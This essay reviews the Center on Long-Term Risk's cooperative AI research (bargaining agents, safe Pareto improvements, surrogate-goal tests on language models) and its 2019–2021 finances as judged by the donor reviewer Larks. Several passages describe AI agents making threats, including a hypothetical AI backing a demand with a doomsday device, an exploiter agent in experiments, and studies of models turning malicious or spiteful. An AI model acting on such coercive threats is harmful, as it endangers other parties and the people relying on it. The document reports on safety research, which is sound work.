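In April 2020, Clifton posted *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, which explained why it isn't enough for each developer to build a cooperative agent. Two teams might separately train agents to behave fairly and end up with different conventions. In his example, a repeated, lopsided version of Chicken, taking turns gives the players average payoffs of 1.75 and 0.5. To equalise the payoffs, they would have to play one outcome twelve times for every seven of the other. Both arrangements are arguably fair, but an agent trained for one could clash repeatedly with an agent trained for the other.

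Agents can also clash because they start from different beliefs, or priors. Suppose a target would lose 5 by giving in and 10 if the threat were carried out. It should give in only if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the threatener is committed to carrying out the threat. A committed threatener who believes the target puts this chance at 60% will make the threat. If the target actually puts it at 40%, it refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat. With a shared prior, the threatener would have foreseen the refusal and made no threat.

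Clifton proposed that developers coordinate on these matters, at least for the highest-stakes encounters. A reader objected that developers who can coordinate so closely might as well deploy one agent instead of two. Another reader replied that developers may only be able to agree on far less than their agents will need. The second reader seems right about the cases that matter most, since rivals often agree on a few rules without merging.

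### Clifton and Riché's experiments

In an October working paper, *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché (2020) built and tested agents of this kind. They called the method learning tit-for-tat, after the strategy of cooperating with cooperators and defecting against defectors. Each agent trains one neural network to maximise the sum of both players' rewards and another to minimise the other player's reward. After every episode of 20 moves, it compares how well the other player's behaviour fits two explanations, that the player is learning to cooperate by the same method or that it is doing something else. If the second fits sufficiently better, the agent punishes the other player for one episode.

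They used two games. One was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the agenda's payoffs and a little random noise. The other was the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin but loses 2 when the other player takes one of its own colour, so both do best if they leave each other's coins alone.

In ten runs of each game, two learning tit-for-tat agents learned to cooperate. Clifton and Riché also built an exploiter, which simulates the other agent's test and defects when it expects to avoid punishment. It eventually cooperated too. When paired with a simple selfish learner, the learning tit-for-tat agent punished it but received low payoffs itself.

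The more revealing experiment tested how suspicious an agent should be. Agents played 4,000 moves of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 per move and mutual defection −2. Two lenient agents averaged −1.11 each, while two strict agents averaged −1.28 and −1.20, probably because they punished each other by mistake. But lenient agents were easier to exploit. Against an exploiter that had correctly guessed its leniency, a lenient agent averaged −1.41 and the exploiter −0.98. The same exploiter averaged −1.81 against a strict agent.

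Clifton and Riché calculated the equilibrium for developers choosing between these designs. In the equilibrium, one developer uses the lenient agent 88% of the time and the strict one 12%, for a payoff of −1.23. The other uses the strict agent 88% of the time and the exploiter 12%, for a payoff of −1.08. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because they depend on payoff differences that are often smaller than the standard errors, which go up to 0.1. In longer games, every pairing of these agents settled into cooperation.

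The experiments show that the scheme can work when its hardest conditions are already met. Both agents know each other's rewards, see every action and use the same welfare function. Clifton and Riché acknowledge that an agent might misrepresent its rewards to get a better deal, and that they say little about how to choose a welfare function. Clifton had identified that choice as a central problem six months earlier. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) studied the problem using tit-for-tat agents with different welfare functions, including one that subtracts a penalty for inequality between the players.

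### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, generalised surrogate goals into safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). They had presented an earlier version at a workshop in 2020. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In the paper's model, people send representatives to play a game and can jointly change the representatives' instructions, including how much to value each outcome. The change is safe if everyone is sure to do at least as well as under the original instructions, even though nobody knows how the representatives will play.

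In the game of Chicken, for example, suppose two drivers send representatives and replace the crash, a loss of 10 for each driver, with a fine of 2. They instruct the representatives to treat the fine as if it were as bad as the crash. The representatives then face the same choices as before and should play the same way. If each stands firm 10% of the time, both still stand firm in 1% of encounters, but each driver's average loss falls from 0.1 to 0.02. The drivers don't need to know the crash rate or agree on who should yield.

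The instruction to treat the fine as a crash is essential. If the representatives cared only about the actual loss of 2, in equilibrium each would stand firm half the time. A quarter of encounters would end in a fine, and each driver would lose 0.5 on average, five times as much as when crashes were real. Making conflict less harmful can therefore leave everyone worse off if it makes them more willing to risk it.

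The guarantee depends on assumptions about how the players behave. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) lists two common ones: players discard any option that is always worse than another, and they play games with the same structure in the same way. The paper also studies promises that others can check afterwards from how the game was played, such as a promise not to use certain actions.

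An SPI benefits everyone if everyone adopts it, but each party must also want to adopt it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies programs that bargain as they normally would and then, if bargaining fails, propose a less destructive outcome. For example, one AI might demand half of the influence over a successor's values, while another demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With such programs, they could make the same demands and, if bargaining failed, struggle for influence without the device.

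DiGiovanni and colleagues found that, under certain assumptions, each agent would choose a program of this kind, and none would end up worse off than if it had conceded everything. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists several weak points in the argument. The argument assumes that agents can check what others would have done in different circumstances, and that they don't expect those who opt out to bargain harder against those who take part. One of the algorithms also needs reworking because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

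### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues know of no experiments on surrogate goals before their own, which they published in April 2026. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version of each scenario has a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The researchers sampled each model 20 times per scenario and measured whether it gave in to surrogate threats as often as it had originally given in to real ones.

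They compared four methods:

- **A prompt** that explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning**, or further training on examples, so that the model answers surrogate threats as it would answer real ones.
- **A three-step procedure.** The model checks for a surrogate threat, translates it into the corresponding real threat, and then answers the translation in a fresh context with no mention of surrogates.
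- **The same procedure with a model fine-tuned to translate.**

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step procedure came close, and the plain prompt did far worse. The order changed when the researchers tested for side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, the three-step procedure changed the models' behaviour by at most 1–5%, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9%, and the plain prompt by more than 10% when the model couldn't reason step by step. The researchers favoured the three-step procedure overall, though GPT-3.5 refused so many translations that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results.

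These results bear on one of Clifton's obstacles, keeping the same propensity to give in, but they don't settle it, because in his payoff table a difference of one percentage point is enough to make the threatener target the true goal again. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were about two years old when the paper came out. Newer models would probably follow the instructions better, but that wouldn't make a threatener believe them. The experiments leave credibility untested because they include no threatener that must decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal. They also let the target only give in or refuse, and every surrogate threat has an obvious real counterpart.

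### Could the research help threateners?

Clifton warned that research on commitment could make threats more effective, and this warning applies to his own remedies. If an AI can prove that it has a surrogate goal, another AI can probably prove that it will carry out a threat.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has a partial reply. It wants cooperative kinds of commitment to advance faster than dangerous ones, and it favours SPIs because they needn't change what anyone demands. Higher demands would make conflict more likely, and lower ones would make an agent easier to exploit. But SPIs leave demands unchanged only if agents don't raise them because they expect an SPI to soften the consequences, which is the problem with the fine in Chicken. The center therefore studies how an agent could show that its demands are the same as they would be without the SPI. The reply doesn't cover research that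 makes all commitments easier to verify.

### Influence and present research

Much of the agenda's traceable influence came through people who worked with the group. Clifton co-authored the 2026 experiments, which cite the agenda, and CLR paid for one researcher's work and some of the computing. Clifton helped spread the idea of surrogate goals and some of the concepts behind SPIs, but didn't originate them. The idea of surrogate goals is older than the agenda, and CLR's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* notes that Oesterheld developed those SPI concepts while at FRI.

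The same review gives a clearer case of the group influencing outside research. Adrian Hutter of Google Zurich wrote a 2020 paper on learning between transparent opponents after conversations at one of the group's 2019 workshops. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, independently came up with an idea similar to surrogate goals, so similarity alone is poor evidence that an idea came from the group.

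CLR also has links to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation between AI systems. By its own assessment in its review of 2021, CLR helped the field of cooperative AI grow by advising a grantmaker, the Center for Emerging Risk Research. In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation published Hammond, Chan and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a long report on the dangers of many AI systems interacting. Clifton and Oesterheld are among its more than 40 authors, so people from the group took part in the wider field, but their authorship doesn't show how much of the report came from the agenda.

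CLR now works on a narrower set of the agenda's questions. In 2020 it planned to build a field around bargaining between learning agents. For 2026 it listed three research areas: the "personas" of language models, safe Pareto improvements, and deciding when it is safe to intervene. The persona work concerns malevolence more than conflict. It began with the finding that a model trained on narrow examples of bad behaviour can become malicious more generally. CLR has since led work on inoculation prompting, a way to prevent this. With partial funding from a Cooperative AI Foundation grant, it has also studied whether training models on zero-sum games makes them spiteful.

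The SPI work is the most direct continuation of the agenda. CLR held a workshop in February 2026 on how AI companies could make SPIs more likely, and participants stressed the need for clearer concepts and for tests of current models, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026). The plan that followed in April gives an example of what could go wrong. A developer might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, but if a war then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal.

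CLR expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, but not with overwhelming probability, so it wants to keep the option open. It is designing tests to detect models that make irreversible commitments without considering the alternatives. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) is a guide to running these tests. CLR acknowledges that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and that results from today's models may not apply to later ones.

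## The accounts and Larks' 2020 review

CLR depends on donations, and it published its budget and reserves with a request for money at the end of 2019 and again in 2020. The figures below come from its plans for 2020 and 2021, except the budget per person and the months of reserves, which are calculated from those figures.

| | Late 2019 | Late 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for the coming year | $994,000 | $1,830,000 |
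| Planned staff (full-time equivalents) | 7.4 | 13.7 |
| Budget per person | $134,000 | $134,000 |
| Reserves | $1,305,000 | $950,000 |
| Months of budget in reserve | 15.8 | 6.2 |
| Fundraising target | $185,000, to reach 18 months | $550,000, to reach 12 months |
| Stretch target | $700,000, to reach 24 months | $1,500,000, to reach 18 months |

The budget grew by 84% because CLR planned to employ 85% more people. The cost per person hardly changed.

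CLR's runway, the time its reserves would last at its planned rate of spending, fell from almost 16 months to about six. CLR drew down $355,000 of its reserves, but its bigger budget contributed slightly more to the fall. At the 2020 rate of spending, $950,000 would have lasted eleven and a half months.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) put its runway at 6.5 months, a little more than its own figures give. It also gave a figure of 7.3 months that included help from the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), a new Swiss nonprofit that had agreed to pay 15% of CLR's costs. CLR had to find the remaining $1,556,000 or so itself, and $950,000 covers 7.3 months of that. The $550,000 target also depended on CERR's contribution. Without it, CLR would have needed $880,000 to reach 12 months of runway.

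### Who paid

Open Philanthropy's $1 million grant to EAF covered two years of research, general operations and grantmaking. Spread evenly, it would have paid for half of the 2020 budget but only slightly more than a quarter of the 2021 budget. Because the grant was recommended in July 2019, it would also run out around the middle of 2021, just as CLR was trying to nearly double in size.

CERR's 15% was worth about $275,000 in 2021. Some CLR staff advised CERR, so its support is weaker evidence of outside approval than a grant from an unconnected funder.

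The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose largest funder is the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, gave CLR about $1.2 million in 2021, more than twice CLR's fundraising target and about two-thirds of its budget for the year. Because the fund combines the views of several evaluators to decide its grants, this funding is the better sign that people outside CLR thought well of it.

### The CLR Fund

The CLR Fund makes grants to outside researchers, and CLR can't use its money for running costs. In 2019 the fund held its first application round and made six grants worth $221,306. It had $600,000 left over, partly because CLR had failed to fill the analyst post that would have handled grants. CLR therefore told donors who liked the fund to give to CLR instead.

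The fund made three grants in 2020, all to help junior researchers build their skills, and still held $576,879 at the end of November. If CLR had been free to spend that money on itself, its runway would have been ten months. CLR had found open application rounds "not to be very valuable so far" and planned to look for promising researchers itself.

Earlier grants led to published work in 2020. Arif Ahmed published two articles on evidential decision theory in the philosophy journal *Mind*, and Kaj Sotala continued a series on models of the mind as a collection of agents.

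It's unclear whether the published totals for CLR's spending include such grants. Larks, who reviews AI safety organisations for donors, gave the totals as about $1.4 million for 2019 and $1.1 million for 2020. A year earlier, Larks had put 2019 spending at $1,125,000. Adding the six grants to that makes about $1.35 million, so the $1.4 million figure may include them. But Larks attributed the increase to higher than expected costs from exchange rates, travel and the move to Britain.

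The 2020 total is about $100,000 above CLR's budget, and the difference could be grants or ordinary overspending. CLR's review of that year gives no amounts for the three grants. The fund's balance fell by only $23,000, but new donations could have replaced money it paid out.

### How Larks judged organisations

Larks writes on the Effective Altruism Forum and has a background in institutional investment. From 2016 to 2021, Larks published a long annual review that weighed each organisation's output against its spending, much as a securities analyst compares companies. The reviews rely mainly on public information and figures from the organisations themselves. Larks also showed CLR a draft of its entry. The entry is therefore an outsider's opinion of CLR's research, but its financial information is CLR's own account.

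Larks concentrated on papers because they are easier to measure than outreach, and because Larks thought that progress on AI safety depends on persuading AI researchers, mostly through good technical work. Larks also thought that most papers on strategy added little and that lobbying governments could backfire. This approach suits CLR's work on game theory and machine learning better than its work on strategy and governance.

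Larks divided each organisation's reserves by its next budget and treated the result as a rough sign of urgency. Donors have reason to dislike very large reserves, which leave money idle and free a charity from having to convince anyone of its value, so Larks was sceptical of charities that said they needed much more than 18 months' worth. CLR's stretch target exceeded 18 months in 2019, but neither of its targets did in 2020.

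Larks calculated that CLR had a runway of 0.6 years. CLR's reserves of $950,000 would cover 0.53 years of the $1.8 million that Larks listed as planned annual spending, or 0.62 years without CERR's share of that spending. Larks probably excluded that share, so the 0.6 years agrees with CLR's figure of 7.3 months.

Seth Baum, who co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), objected to the 18-month limit in a comment on the 2019 review. He thought it might put off senior people with families and mortgages, because good work doesn't guarantee future donations. Another reader worried that a charity with little money would chase quick, impressive results. Baum's institute was raising money too, but the objection applies well to CLR, which in 2020 had enough money for about half a year and was trying to build a research team that would take years to produce results.

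### The verdict on CLR

Larks called suffering-focused ethics "a quite misguided view, albeit one they seem to approach thoughtfully". Larks gave no argument for this in the 2020 review, and wrote almost the same sentence in 2019 and 2021. The disagreement was about values, and nothing CLR did in 2020 seems to have affected it.

Larks' comments on CLR's research are short. Larks thought only the point about differing priors was new in Clifton's post on equilibrium and prior selection, and described Clifton and Riché's experiments in two sentences without judging them. Larks called a report about malevolent people detailed and said it covered a topic Larks hadn't seen much about before.

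### The report on malevolent actors

David Althaus and Tobias Baumann published *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* in April 2020. Baumann worked at the Center for Reducing Suffering, a separate organisation. The report is about people with strong "dark" traits such as narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and a readiness to manipulate others. Dictators with such traits have been involved in some of the worst catastrophes in history. Advanced AI or whole brain emulation, which means running a copy of a brain on a computer, could give such people far more power.

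Althaus and Baumann suggested developing hard-to-cheat tests for these traits and using the tests to screen people for powerful positions. They also considered selecting against the traits if genetic enhancement of humans ever becomes practical, and warned that this could do unintended harm.

The danger is easier to accept than the remedies. A dictator already in power won't take a test, and an aspiring one could use a test to disqualify rivals. But the concern doesn't depend on suffering-focused ethics, since almost everyone has a reason to keep sadists away from powerful technology.

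By the end of 2020, CLR had extended the idea of malevolence from people to machines and was investigating how an AI system might develop a preference for others' suffering. It was also investigating whether grants could reduce the influence of malevolent people. CLR credited the report with creating a new cause area for itself and others, but most of the work that followed was still internal.

### Where Larks gave money

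Larks wrote the conclusion in rot13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that readers could make up their own minds first. According to the decoded text, Larks planned a significant donation to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and would probably also give to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which hires staff and buys services for university research groups. The third choice was the Long-Term Future Fund, which Larks valued for its grants to small projects that individual donors couldn't easily find.

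Larks didn't mention CLR in the conclusion. GCRI and AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress, are also missing, so the omission isn't a judgement against CLR specifically. The table compares some of the organisations in the 2020 review. The fourth column gives the number of works Larks discussed in each organisation's own entry.

| Organisation | Spent in 2020 | Runway in years | Works discussed | Larks' decision |
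|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | $1,650,000 | 1.8 | 10 | Significant donation |
| BERI | $3,120,000 | 1.0 | 0 | Probable donation |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $7,500,000 | 2.1 | 3 | Declined |
| CLR | $1,100,000 | 0.6 | 3 | Not mentioned |
| AI Impacts | $300,000 | 0.95 | 6 | Not mentioned |
| GCRI | $300,000 | 1.5 | 4 | Not mentioned |

Among the organisations for which Larks calculated a runway, only AI Safety Camp, a small volunteer-run project, had a shorter one than CLR. CLR was also one of the few asking the public for money. But urgency did not decide Larks' donations, as CHAI received one despite having three times CLR's runway.

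Larks described the final choice as subjective, and it seems to have depended mostly on research quality and whether more money would help. The number of works didn't decide it. AI Impacts had twice as many as CLR for less than a third of the money. In such a count, a short note on Atari games equals a textbook, and Larks warned that the ten works for CHAI were only a sample.

Larks' donation to the Long-Term Future Fund was unlikely to reach the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). In the comments on CLR's plans for 2021, a reader asked whether the fund supported CLR and, if not, why. The answer was that CLR was a better fit for larger funders because the fund concentrated on new projects.

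### What a count of papers misses

Larks hoped that each organisation's output would be steady enough for a single year to be a fair sample, but CLR's was not. In 2019 Larks found no work directly relevant to AI alignment with a lead author from FRI, compared with four papers the year before. Larks discussed three works in CLR's entry for 2020 and five in its entry for 2021. Someone who read only the 2019 review would have seen more than $1.1 million of spending and no such papers.

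Larks never assessed Clifton's agenda, the group's main output of 2019. It came out in December, when Larks was finishing that year's review. Larks tried to cover papers from that month in the 2020 review, and did so for other groups, but the agenda has no entry there. The 2021 review starts from December 2020. Larks had no rule against research agendas, since the 2020 review includes a long, favourable comment on one by Andrew Critch and David Krueger. Larks most likely missed Clifton's agenda because of when it came out.

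The 2020 review also omits most of the public research CLR listed for that year. CLR listed ten items, one of them a series of four posts, and Larks discussed three. The missing items include Anni Leskelä's post on commitment and credibility and three posts by Daniel Kokotajlo. Another was an early version of the paper on safe Pareto improvements, which Larks reviewed a year later. Larks questioned whether its method needed agents, since the people giving the instructions already had to be so competent. Not every item should be credited to CLR, however. The safe Pareto improvements paper was written by people at Duke University, and another item by someone who worked at Google.

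A review of published papers also leaves out capacity building and internal research, which CLR counted as its main successes of 2020. Larks acknowledged this problem, asking, "how can we judge researchers if we cannot read their work?" Funding secret research invites abuse, but refusing to fund it may push researchers to publish dangerous findings.

Larks had donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for years but stopped in 2019 because the institute kept most of its results private, and declined again in 2020. CLR's case was less serious, because it promised to publish more in 2021 and donors could check a year later whether it had.

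CLR did publish more, but not dramatically more. Clifton posted two pieces on bargaining in February and March 2021. Julian Stastny, a researcher CLR had hired in 2020, led a paper on games in which the players disagree about which cooperative outcome is best. Stastny's paper is some evidence that the capacity was real. It's hard to tell whether the extra output was worth the extra cost, because the 2021 review doesn't give CLR's spending or reserves. Larks also warned that year of undisclosed conflicts of interest that could involve any of the organisations, and donated only to the Long-Term Future Fund.

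Larks recognised that judging by past output puts young organisations at a disadvantage. Larks thought people who know a new organisation well should fund it first, and the wider public should follow once it has a record. CLR wasn't new in 2020, but most of its research team was. By that reasoning, it made sense for CLR to rely for a while on funders such as CERR and Open Philanthropy, and for donors who didn't know it well to hold off until the team had a record.

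### CLR's case to donors

In late 2019 the Center on Long-Term Risk set out when it made sense to support the group. A donor should want to improve the long-term future and have significant confidence in CLR's priorities and strategy. For example, the donor might see at least a 5–10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. The donor should also accept at least one of these:

- some form of suffering-focused ethics deserves significant credence
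- s-risks are not unlikely compared with very good futures
- work on s-risks is especially neglected and reasonably tractable

CLR advised everyone else to give to EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund among others, or to a donor lottery. In a donor lottery, donors pool their money and a randomly chosen winner decides where it goes.

Larks' ethical objection concerns only the first item on that list, so it doesn't rule out a donation. Larks could still have supported CLR on either of the other grounds, but the reviews don't discuss them. The second item is hard to argue for, since EAF's managers had themselves written that most researchers in the field expect the long-term future to be very positive. For a donor with ordinary ethical views, the case rests mainly on neglect and tractability. Neglect is fairly easy to show for such a small field, but tractability was much harder to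 judge in 2020, when the group had only just begun to test its ideas.

It was also difficult for an outsider to gain confidence in CLR's strategy. CLR had assessed itself, and Larks had not reviewed the document that explained most of CLR's research plans. For 2021, CLR wanted a research lead and at least two full-time researchers in each priority area. It was also considering a separate machine learning lab and an institute at a university. But it stated its fundraising targets in months of reserves and didn't connect them to any of these plans. A donor could work out that another $100,000 would keep CLR going for about three weeks, but not which research wouldn't happen without it.
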